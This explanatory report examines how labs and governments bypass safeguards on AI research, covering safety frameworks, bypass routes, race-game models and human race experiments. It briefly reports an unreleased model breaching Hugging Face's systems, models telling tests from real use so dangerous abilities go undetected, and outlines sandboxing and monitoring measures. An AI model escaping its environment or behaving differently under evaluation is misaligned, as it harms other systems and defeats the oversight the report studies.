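# Do Decisionmakers Bypass Safeguards on AI Research? The Evidence, and the Institutions That Make Safeguards Last

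## Safeguards on AI research and the ways they can be bypassed

A safeguard on AI research is a rule or measure that limits how people train, test, store, use or release AI, in order to prevent serious harm. For example, a stolen model could help a small group build a biological weapon, or a model could escape its test environment and attack other computers. Many safeguards come from the frontier labs, the companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models, and some come from governments. The people who set a safeguard can usually relax it, and they may want to when waiting lets a rival company or country move ahead. Bypass means any way in which people with authority avoid the effect of a safeguard, whether or not they break a rule.

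### Where safeguards apply

Developers build a model in stages, and different safeguards matter at each. The first stage is pretraining, in which they feed the model huge quantities of text, images and audio. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which encode everything the model has learned. The obvious safeguard at this stage is to protect the weights from theft. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief therefore avoids the training cost and can run the model cheaply, without the filters and usage rules the lab built around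 it.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each can probably stop: amateurs at level 1, professionals making opportunistic attempts at level 2, criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders at level 3, most standard operations by leading state hacking groups at level 4, and most top-priority operations by the most capable states at level 5. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the levels to research know-how, which is harder to guard because some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

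Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes bad ones, often on tasks where the model writes and runs code. Because the model acts on a computer during this training, labs try to isolate that computer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes software sandboxes that restrict what the model can do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying hardware, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI restructured its systems this way after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

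The safeguard during and after training is a required test, in which the lab checks whether the model can, for example, find unknown flaws in secure software or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues point out that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected.

Internal use means that a lab's own staff and systems use a model, including for AI research, before or without public release. Monitoring is the main safeguard at this stage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one such system, in which classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If an alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and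 otherwise they should pause the activity.

At release, the typical safeguard is a sign-off, meaning that a named person or committee must approve before outsiders get access. This comes too late to address a theft or an escape that happened inside the lab months earlier, so the stage at which a rule takes effect matters a great deal.

### Safety frameworks, and who decides

Labs set out many of these rules in a safety framework, a published policy that specifies which safeguards are required for which model capabilities. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The core of most frameworks is an if-then commitment. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons, then the lab will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. The level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold.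 Some frameworks add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development, whatever the release plans. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can discover unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

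In most labs, top management decides whether a model has reached such a level and what to do about it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and company leadership makes the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role. Such an argument is that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already create it.

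Such arrangements are uncommon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer. In government, a minister or agency head makes the decision and may have waiver authority, the formal power to set a requirement aside.

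Safeguards take up these people's time and computing power, and they inconvenience researchers. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, and that it had kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI also estimated that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it monitors. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said of the work needed to meet the new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (BusinessToday, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

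Experts disagree about how much productivity and collaboration is worth giving up for security. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The measures that reduce productivity and collaboration most were also the most controversial, so a decisionmaker who wants to skip one can probably find a respectable expert who agrees.

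### Five routes around a safeguard

The most visible way for a lab or government to bypass a safeguard is to rewrite it, perhaps through the proper procedure, so that it demands less. Small edits are enough. Google DeepMind's framework once tied a threshold to AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version dropped both the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates." Outsiders could have checked the original figure, but somebody inside the company has to interpret the new phrase. Legal backing does not entirely prevent such rewriting. California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but the developer still writes the framework.

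A second route is to use an exception or waiver, which leaves the rule in place but sets it aside for the case at hand. A framework may itself allow this through a competitor clause, which lets a lab lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored had such a clause. They worry that these clauses reinforce each other, since each lab that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has raised the opposite concern, that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage against a careless one. Both concerns can be valid. Vague wording has much the same effect as a formal exception, and most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing.

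Decisionmakers can also bypass a safeguard by judging that the model has not crossed the threshold that triggers it. This requires no rule change or exception, and it may leave no public record. It is possible because thresholds depend on estimates. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a lab meets either condition.

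Whether a safeguard takes effect can depend on who bears the burden of proof. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested Astra, an upcoming model, concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and therefore tightened controls. With the same test results, a lab that required proof that the model had crossed the threshold could have left its controls unchanged.

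Decisionmakers can also accept a rule, agree that it applies, and then apply it late or only in part. After raising its security standard in August 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to upgraded environments. Had it let them run during the move, the new standard would have covered only some of the work until the migration finished. Delay is hardest to spot when a lab never specified what it would do. Stelling and colleagues observe that companies often commit to "developing" safeguards later without specifying them in advance, which leaves outsiders with no clear point at which to call the company late.

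The last route is to remove the person or body that would object. Executives can dismiss a safety officer, dissolve a team, leave a post vacant or stop inviting a committee to important meetings. The rules stay the same, but the next decision meets less resistance. Outsiders can notice only if they knew who was supposed to object. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, but the company later replaced the names with "appropriate governance function." The councils may well have continued unchanged, but a reader of the newer text could not tell.

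### Telling a bypass from a justified revision

Some safeguards should be removed, because labs wrote their frameworks for capabilities that did not yet exist, and some of their guesses were bound to be wrong or wasteful. Four tests help to separate a justified revision from a bypass, but they only make sense for changes that weaken a safeguard. For example, BusinessToday described OpenAI's rewrite of its framework as adding monitoring and stricter protections, though the timing alone might look suspicious. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the rewrite just as its models were approaching the thresholds.

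*Did the change come well before the rule began to bind?* A rule binds when it would force a developer to do something the developer would otherwise avoid. Convenience is an unlikely motive if a lab loosens a threshold years before any model gets near it, but it is the first motive to suspect if the lab does so in the week when the threshold would block a release. This test can mislead, because people learn most about a rule when they first have to apply it, so honest corrections will also tend to come just as the rule begins to bind.

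Stelling and colleagues argue that unless decisionmakers publish a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change to a safeguard reflects learning or weakens it. Published reasons may be rationalizations, but critics can at least check them against later events.

*Did anyone assess the added risk?* The assessment should estimate how much more danger the looser rule allows. A comparison with rivals is not enough, because if every lab adds only a little to an already high risk, each can truthfully call its own share small. Anthropic now publishes reports that cover both the total risk and its own contribution. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, notes that this lets the company signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it goes ahead.

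One test of a change to a lab's rules is whether someone without a stake approved it. Anthropic's conditions for the outside reviewers of its risk reports are a useful definition of having no stake: no financial interest in the company, no close personal ties to anyone there, and a livelihood that does not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Those reviewers comment on decisions but cannot approve or block them. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Most changes that labs make to their own rules, including sensible ones, will therefore currently fail this test.

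When the tests disagree, timing and independent approval probably deserve more weight than published reasons. A company under pressure can quickly write a good explanation, but it cannot change when it made the decision, and it will struggle to find a disinterested person willing to approve a bad decision.

The tests can be applied only to events that are known to have happened, which is the main difficulty with all the evidence. A lab that quietly delays a training run to fix its security may never mention it, and one that quietly decides a threshold does not apply has even less reason to. Outside checks on compliance are rare because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. A published framework is an unreliable guide to practice, because a company may tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public text, or do the reverse. Cases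 mostly come to light when they leave a trace, such as an edited document, a resignation, a leak, an incident too large to hide, or a pause the company wanted to announce. Rewritten rules are therefore probably overrepresented and quiet judgments about thresholds underrepresented, and nobody can calculate a rate of bypass from the known cases.

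## What formal models of an AI race predict

Economists and philosophers have modeled races between AI developers as games, in which each player's payoff depends on its own action and the actions of the others. A small example can show the mechanism that most of these models share.

### A two-lab game

Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can keep a safeguard or skip it. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A lab that skips while its rival keeps moves faster and wins 80% of the time. Each lab that skips also adds a 10% chance of a disaster, in which each lab loses 200, whoever caused it.

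If both labs keep the safeguard, each expects 50. If only one skips it, that lab expects 80 from the prize minus 20 for a 10% chance of losing 200, which leaves 60. The other lab expects 20 from the prize and bears the same risk, which leaves 0. If both skip it, each expects 50 from the prize but faces a 20% chance of losing 200, which leaves 10.

| Expected payoff to a lab | Rival keeps | Rival skips |
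|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps the safeguard | 50 | 0 |
| Lab skips it | 60 | 10 |

Whatever its rival does, a lab's payoff is 10 higher if it skips safeguards, because it gains 30 from better odds and loses 20 from extra risk. Skipping is therefore what game theorists call a dominant option. It also lowers the rival's payoff by 50, but the lab doesn't count that loss. As a result, both labs skip and get 10 each, when they could both have had 50.

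The race is a collective action problem: each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all end up worse off than if everyone had held back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI companies that all invest less in safety than they would like, while their relative positions stay about the same. Anthropic has made this argument about its own safety rules.

A penalty for skipping the safeguard changes the outcome if it exceeds 10. With a penalty of 15, skipping yields 45 against a careful rival and −5 against a careless one, while keeping the safeguard yields 50 and 0. Both labs then keep it, and neither pays the penalty. If the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 40 to have the same effect. The penalty also has to be large relative to the gain from being first. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is little more than 1% of what GPT-4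 reportedly cost to train, so it would probably not deter a lab that expected that gain to be large.

### How much safety a racing lab gives up

In the best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of n teams picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Each team also has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

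Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The team already wins one time in n, and the extra disaster risk of ε in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if µ is at least en. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike each other's success more.

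Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for better-informed teams. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams cut the most corners. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team looks only at its lead Δ over the runner-up and chooses s = Δ/e, up to full safety. That is the most caution it can afford before the runner-up would find it worthwhile to undercut it. With µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

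| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that does not know it is behind has less reason to gamble. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when µ and enmity are both low, but ignorance is never more dangerous than either. Frontier labs release models that anyone can compare, so they are probably closer to the right-hand column than to the left, though each also has unreleased models its rivals cannot see.

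*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to study which behavior spreads when developers copy whoever seems to be doing better. Two teams race through W rounds of development. A careful team pays a small cost each round, and a careless team moves s times as fast. Each round brings revenue b, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize B. With probability p, a team that never takes precautions suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

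When the final prize is much larger than the revenue earned along the way, the result depends on how many times faster carelessness makes a team (s) and the probability that a careless team loses the prize (p). Two careless teams split the prize sooner than two careful ones but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so they do better on average if s(1 − p) is above 1. Caution is therefore better for the group when p exceeds 1 − 1/s, but it spreads only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). The second threshold is higher because a careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where carelessness takes over even though all the teams would be better off careful.

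When the chance of a serious setback is below 33%, the model favors risk-taking, and a rule against it would lower the average payoff. That average covers only the teams in the race. A 30% chance of a serious setback might be acceptable to two companies that expect a huge prize but bad for everyone else, so this part of the result is weak guidance for a regulator.

The length of the race also matters. With one set of parameters, the prize is 10,000 and each round brings in 4. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and speed decides the outcome. Over a million rounds, it adds only 0.01 per round, and careful teams take over as long as unsafe teams run a high enough risk of a setback or of being caught. So believing that the race will end soon could by itself make labs less careful, even if they are wrong.

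### Whether more rivals mean more danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams raises the risk in most cases. One exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Han and colleagues also find that more teams widen the dilemma zone, since a single careless team is enough to win the race.

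*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. The ε/n term from the earlier derivation suggests that this happens because a firm's own carelessness hurts it most when it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals.

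Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. The worked game shows how this can happen if the cost of a disaster rises from 200 to 290. If both labs skip the safeguard, each expects to lose 8 (50 from the prize minus 58 for the risk), but a lab that kept its safeguard while the other skipped would expect to lose 9. So both skip, even though each would lose less by not playing. In the 2026 model, dropping out does not help a firm much, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would still reach it. In an account of the paper by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This is one of several possible explanations for why some executives warn about catastrophe while building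 the technology.

The same critical number of firms determines whether limiting resources such as computing power helps. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With many firms, they also make catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. With few firms, they make it less likely, so a cap on computing power could backfire by leaving firms less to spend on safety. This is probably because a firm that expects to profit from AGI has something to protect, so it puts enough of any extra resources into safety to lower the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The hard part would be knowing whether the industry is above or below the critical number, which nobody has measured.

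One of the three had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of players. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who each choose how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make a player's product stronger, but the technology becomes catastrophic past some unknown level of looseness. If any player exceeds that level, every player loses 1. Otherwise one player wins a prize worth π, and each player's chance of winning is proportional to its looseness raised to the power α. When α is high, a small advantage in looseness makes a player almost certain to win.

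A player who is stricter than its loosest rival gives up strength without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same looseness. The player who values winning most alone determines how loose that is. If risk rises linearly with looseness, the probability of catastrophe with N players, in the safest equilibrium that has some restrictions, is 1 / (1 + [N²/(N − 1)] × [(1 + π/N)/(απ)]), where π is the value of winning relative to the harm of a catastrophe. If π is 0.1 and α is 30, the probability is 42% with two players and 32% with five. Risk is highest with two players, and a single developer would be safer than either two or five.

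The models disagree because they make different assumptions about when carelessness is dangerous. In Armstrong's race, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team gives the risk less weight the less likely it is to win. In Polborn's game, the least careful player endangers everyone, including itself, whether or not it wins, and each extra rival makes a small reduction in care less likely to win the prize. The Hugging Face breach, by a model OpenAI had not released, suggests that a lab's AI can do damage even if the lab wins nothing. That favors Polborn's assumption, at least for accidents inside a lab.

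*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models labs choosing how much computing power to put into making AI more capable, during the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts in every field. The effect of adding labs depends on how much danger each one adds. If each lab adds a smaller share of a fixed total danger as the industry grows, the chance of catastrophe in an illustrative scenario rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs can slow down as rivals join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan computed because there are more sources of it.

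### When one lab's restraint slows the others

In the worked game, one lab's promise to keep its safeguard changes nothing, because its rival gains 10 by skipping either way. In a richer model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to move cautiously, its rivals should slow down as well, and all of them can gain. A firm that could quietly speed up again would give its rivals no reason to slow down.

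Gan works out when a small amount of restraint by one lab leads its rivals to slow down too. In a race among N labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. With two labs any prize is enough, with three the prize must be more than three times that value, and with four more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up to take the business the cautious lab has given up. Even when rivals slow down, they do so only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

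*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger from racing is low, both firms race. If it is high, at least one would rather pause than race forever, so a permanent race cannot last, but the firms can keep moving together at the speed of safety research. In between, either racing or moving together can last, because each firm will do what it expects its rival to do. The threat that any cheating will set off a permanent race can then be enough to hold the firms back without government intervention.

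This works only if a firm can see its rival cheating. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that see a rival's progress only when it deploys a new model, some time after building it. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build in secret, and in the middle range a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found that teams were safer when they knew less about each other. Their teams choose once and cannot react, so knowing more can only tempt them to take more risks. Labs do react to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to whether labs should disclose their internal models.

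An agreement can also include its own penalty for cheating. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), teams choose before the race whether to sign a mutual promise to be careful. The other team or an outside institution slows down any team that signs and then cheats, while teams that refuse to sign may take risks freely. In the model, punishing all risk-takers did harm when the risk was low. Voluntary agreements avoided this harm and did not require a regulator to know in advance how dangerous the technology was. SB 53 has roughly this form, except that a lab can rewrite its promise during the race.

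### When the assumptions fail

The results of all these models depend on the winner gaining a lot. In the worked game, skipping the safeguard raises a lab's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, so if the prize is worth less than about 67, the expected gain is under 20 and both labs keep the safeguard. The decisiveness of a lead can matter as much as the size of the prize. In Polborn's two-player example, lowering α from 30 to 3 cuts the probability of catastrophe from 42% to about 7%. In Gan's scenario, halving the contest's decisiveness cuts that probability from 75% to 49%.

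Critics doubt that the first lab or country to build AGI would gain so much. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If customers can switch to whichever model is best this month, being first is worth less. But executives act on what they believe winning is worth, so a lab that wrongly expects to win everything will behave as the formal models predict until it finds out otherwise.

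The models also assume that safeguards slow labs down. If skipping a safeguard gave a lab no advantage, the lab would win half the time against a careful rival and expect 50 − 20 = 30, so it would do better to keep the safeguard. In the game, skipping is worthwhile only if it raises the lab's chance of winning above 70%, so labs would keep any safeguard that slows them too little for skipping it to do that. Some real safeguards probably meet that condition. Others, such as OpenAI's monitoring, use a good deal of computing power. Skipping safeguards can also cause delays, as OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face breach suggests.

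Labs may still be under pressure to move fast even if a rule requires them to spend more on safety. In Gan's scenario, requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The probability would fall further, but the labs respond to the rule by raising the share they put into capability research from 50% to 75%.

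The last assumption is that the harm falls on everyone in the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues build this in by giving every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. Suppose instead that after an accident in the worked game, the lab that caused it loses 200 and the other loses nothing. Both labs still skip, because skipping still gains a lab 30 in prize money against an expected loss of 20. Each ends up with 30, which is more than the 10 it gets when accidents harm both labs but less than the 50 it would get if neither skipped. Han and colleagues likewise found that whether a setback hit one team or all of them made no difference to the result in a short race.

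A lab would keep the safeguard if it stood to lose more than 300 in an accident, whether through lawsuits, lost customers or the destruction of the company. For example, if the responsible lab also had to compensate its rival, it would lose 400 in an accident, and its average loss from skipping the safeguard would be 40. Labs that believed they would lose that much would keep the safeguard without needing a promise from each other, so they would not face a prisoner's dilemma (the standard name for a game with payoffs like those in the table). A 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, disputes the label and invites readers to enter their own probability of doom, and whether the label fits does depend on the numbers.

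The opposite case, in which most of the harm falls on outsiders, is more worrying for a regulator. Suppose a disaster harms each lab by 50 and the public by 10,000. Each lab gains 25 by skipping safeguards, and if both skip them, each still gets 40. The labs would lose little, so they would have little reason to ask for a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita argues that AI companies may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to keep pace with rivals. That argument applies mainly to harms the companies themselves fear, such as losing control of an AI, and less to harms that would fall on others.

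### What the models can and cannot establish

The models can show that certain incentives are enough to make labs skip safeguards. In the worked game, both labs skip them even though neither is ignorant of the risk, short-sighted or hostile to the other. A government that replaced reckless executives with careful ones but left the payoffs alone might therefore change little. The models are also useful for identifying which assumptions a policy depends on, such as the number of competitors.

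Formal models cannot show how often real executives yield, because the numbers that would determine it are assumptions. Gan, for example, assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the decisiveness of the contest so that the model produces that figure. The 75% probability of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes such numbers as a scenario. The finding that competition for the prize drives the race depends largely on these choices. That competition accounts for 91% or 39% of the extra risk, depending on the order in which Gan removes the causes of racing.

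Evidence on the race between countries is also limited. RAND's model of states deciding whether to accelerate toward AGI suggests that their incentives will continue to favor acceleration, but RAND acknowledges that the model leaves out much of the complexity of the actual race. Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the race was not easily accessible.

The players in these models are also simpler than labs. Each is a single decisionmaker that sets one level of caution. A real lab has a board, a safety team and employees who may resign, and it can bypass a safeguard by reinterpreting a threshold without visibly lowering its standards. Experiments with human players, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, test how people behave when they face payoffs like these.

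## How people behave in race experiments and war games

Researchers have studied how people behave in technology races in two main ways. Some pay volunteers to play a simplified race and record every choice. Others ask experts to play executives and officials and watch them handle an invented crisis for a few hours. Neither method puts a real safeguard at stake, but both use human players, who may calculate less carefully than those in a formal model.

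Economists have run contest experiments for decades. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han review them in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants often take more risk when it improves their standing, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. The effect varies with the rules and with participants' past wins and losses. These contests rarely let players speed up by adding to a danger that builds over many rounds, as AI developers can by skipping a safeguard. Fernández Domingos and Han designed a game that includes this choice.

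### A race for two pounds

Researchers recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each participant ran an imaginary company competing for "technological supremacy." In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They chose at the same time and then saw each other's choice. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody could plan around a known last round. Races last nine rounds on average under this rule.

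In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. At the end, the player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers kept their round payments and faced no setback.

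The formulas in the paper give these average earnings for players who never change their approach:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones, so the players have no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, two careful players do far better, and a player gains nothing by always being reckless against a careful rival.

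However, a single Unsafe move still raises expected earnings. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe. That player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with a 7% chance of a setback in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group. The player's expected earnings are about 103 and 99 respectively, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. One Unsafe move is therefore tempting even when the maximum risk is very high, which may help explain the results.

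### Two failed predictions

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They predicted that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk would predict Unsafe choices. They measured this appetite by asking each participant to pick one of six coin flips, ranging from one that paid 28 units either way to one that paid 2 or 70.

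The results supported neither prediction. The main analysis covers 338 participants and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round onward. Both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Participants' choice of coin flip did not predict their behavior in the race. If anything, those who chose riskier coin flips were slightly more careful, the opposite of what was predicted.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the gap between it and each of the other groups is narrowly significant by the usual statistical test. So the level of risk may matter after all when it is low enough. But the groups played at different times, starting in June, August and November 2024, and they differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.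 When the researchers control for such differences, the gap is no longer significant.

The results fit poorly with the kind of model that inspired the experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after opening with either Safe or Unsafe. With standard settings, the model predicts almost no Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 90%. It comes close to the data only with settings that make players' behavior very noisy. The participants seem to have adjusted to the risk much less than the theory implies.

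### What the course of the race explains

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at whether people were responding to what happened during the race. The table shows how much each feature multiplied the odds that a player would choose Unsafe, meaning the probability of choosing Unsafe divided by the probability of not choosing it. If a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, multiplying the odds by 2.3 raises that to 70%, and multiplying by 1.3 raises it to 57%.

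| Feature of the race after the previous round | Simple regression | Regression with interactions | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival had just chosen Unsafe | × 2.3 | × 1.8 | × 1.3 |
| Player had just chosen Unsafe | × 1.0 | × 0.8 | × 0.5 |
| Each step of lead over the rival | × 1.1 | × 0.7 | × 0.8 |

The regression with interactions lets each feature's effect depend on the other features, so its figures apply to a baseline case, a roughly even race in which both players had just chosen Safe.

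The best-supported finding is that people follow a rival in taking risks. In both regressions the effect is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. In the preregistered model it is smaller and just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). That model includes a separate baseline level of recklessness for each pair, which may absorb some of the players' influence on each other.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much weaker, although it gave the paper its title. In the regression with interactions, each step of lead cuts the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05). Without the player's first-round choice, the same regression gives a 21% reduction that is not significant. The simple regression shows a slight effect in the opposite direction. The effect also seems to reverse for a player who has just chosen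 Unsafe against a Safe rival. The coefficients imply that each step of lead then raises the odds of another Unsafe choice by about 19%. This may be because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so those in front include many who would have chosen it anyway.

Fernández Domingos and Han call these findings exploratory. Researchers who search for patterns after their predictions fail can try many variables and combinations, and some will look significant by luck. The fullest regression estimates ten effects, apart from the control variables for personal background. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one passed the 5% test. The effect of lead could easily be due to luck. The effect of the rival's move in the regressions is too strong for that, but players may not be reacting to that move, because each choice depends on everything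 both players have done so far. A new experiment could settle this by pairing people with a computer that chooses Unsafe at random moments. If people still took more risks just after the computer chose Unsafe, its move would be the cause.

Language models seem to be poor substitutes for human participants in these experiments. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven models. The models could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic or changing the response labels could change their choices, even though the game was the same. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play also reacted differently to their rivals. In races with three to five players, recklessness did not rise steadily with the number of players, but because the models were so erratic, this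 is weak evidence about the disputed effect of adding competitors.

### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment cannot show that competition made anyone more reckless, because every participant had a rival and the groups differed only in how much risk they faced. Showing that would require a comparison group of people who played alone or for a prize that did not depend on beating someone.

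The design also leaves out harm to others. A setback took away only the winner's own earnings, while a stolen model or an escaped AI could hurt millions of people who had no part in the race. This could bias the results either way, because people may be more careful with strangers' lives than with their own £2, or less careful when somebody else suffers the harm. Losing also made a player completely safe, whereas a lab that comes second can't escape a catastrophe. At a maximum risk of 90%, the evolutionary model favors players who stay half a step behind a reckless rival, because they keep their small earnings and never face a setback.

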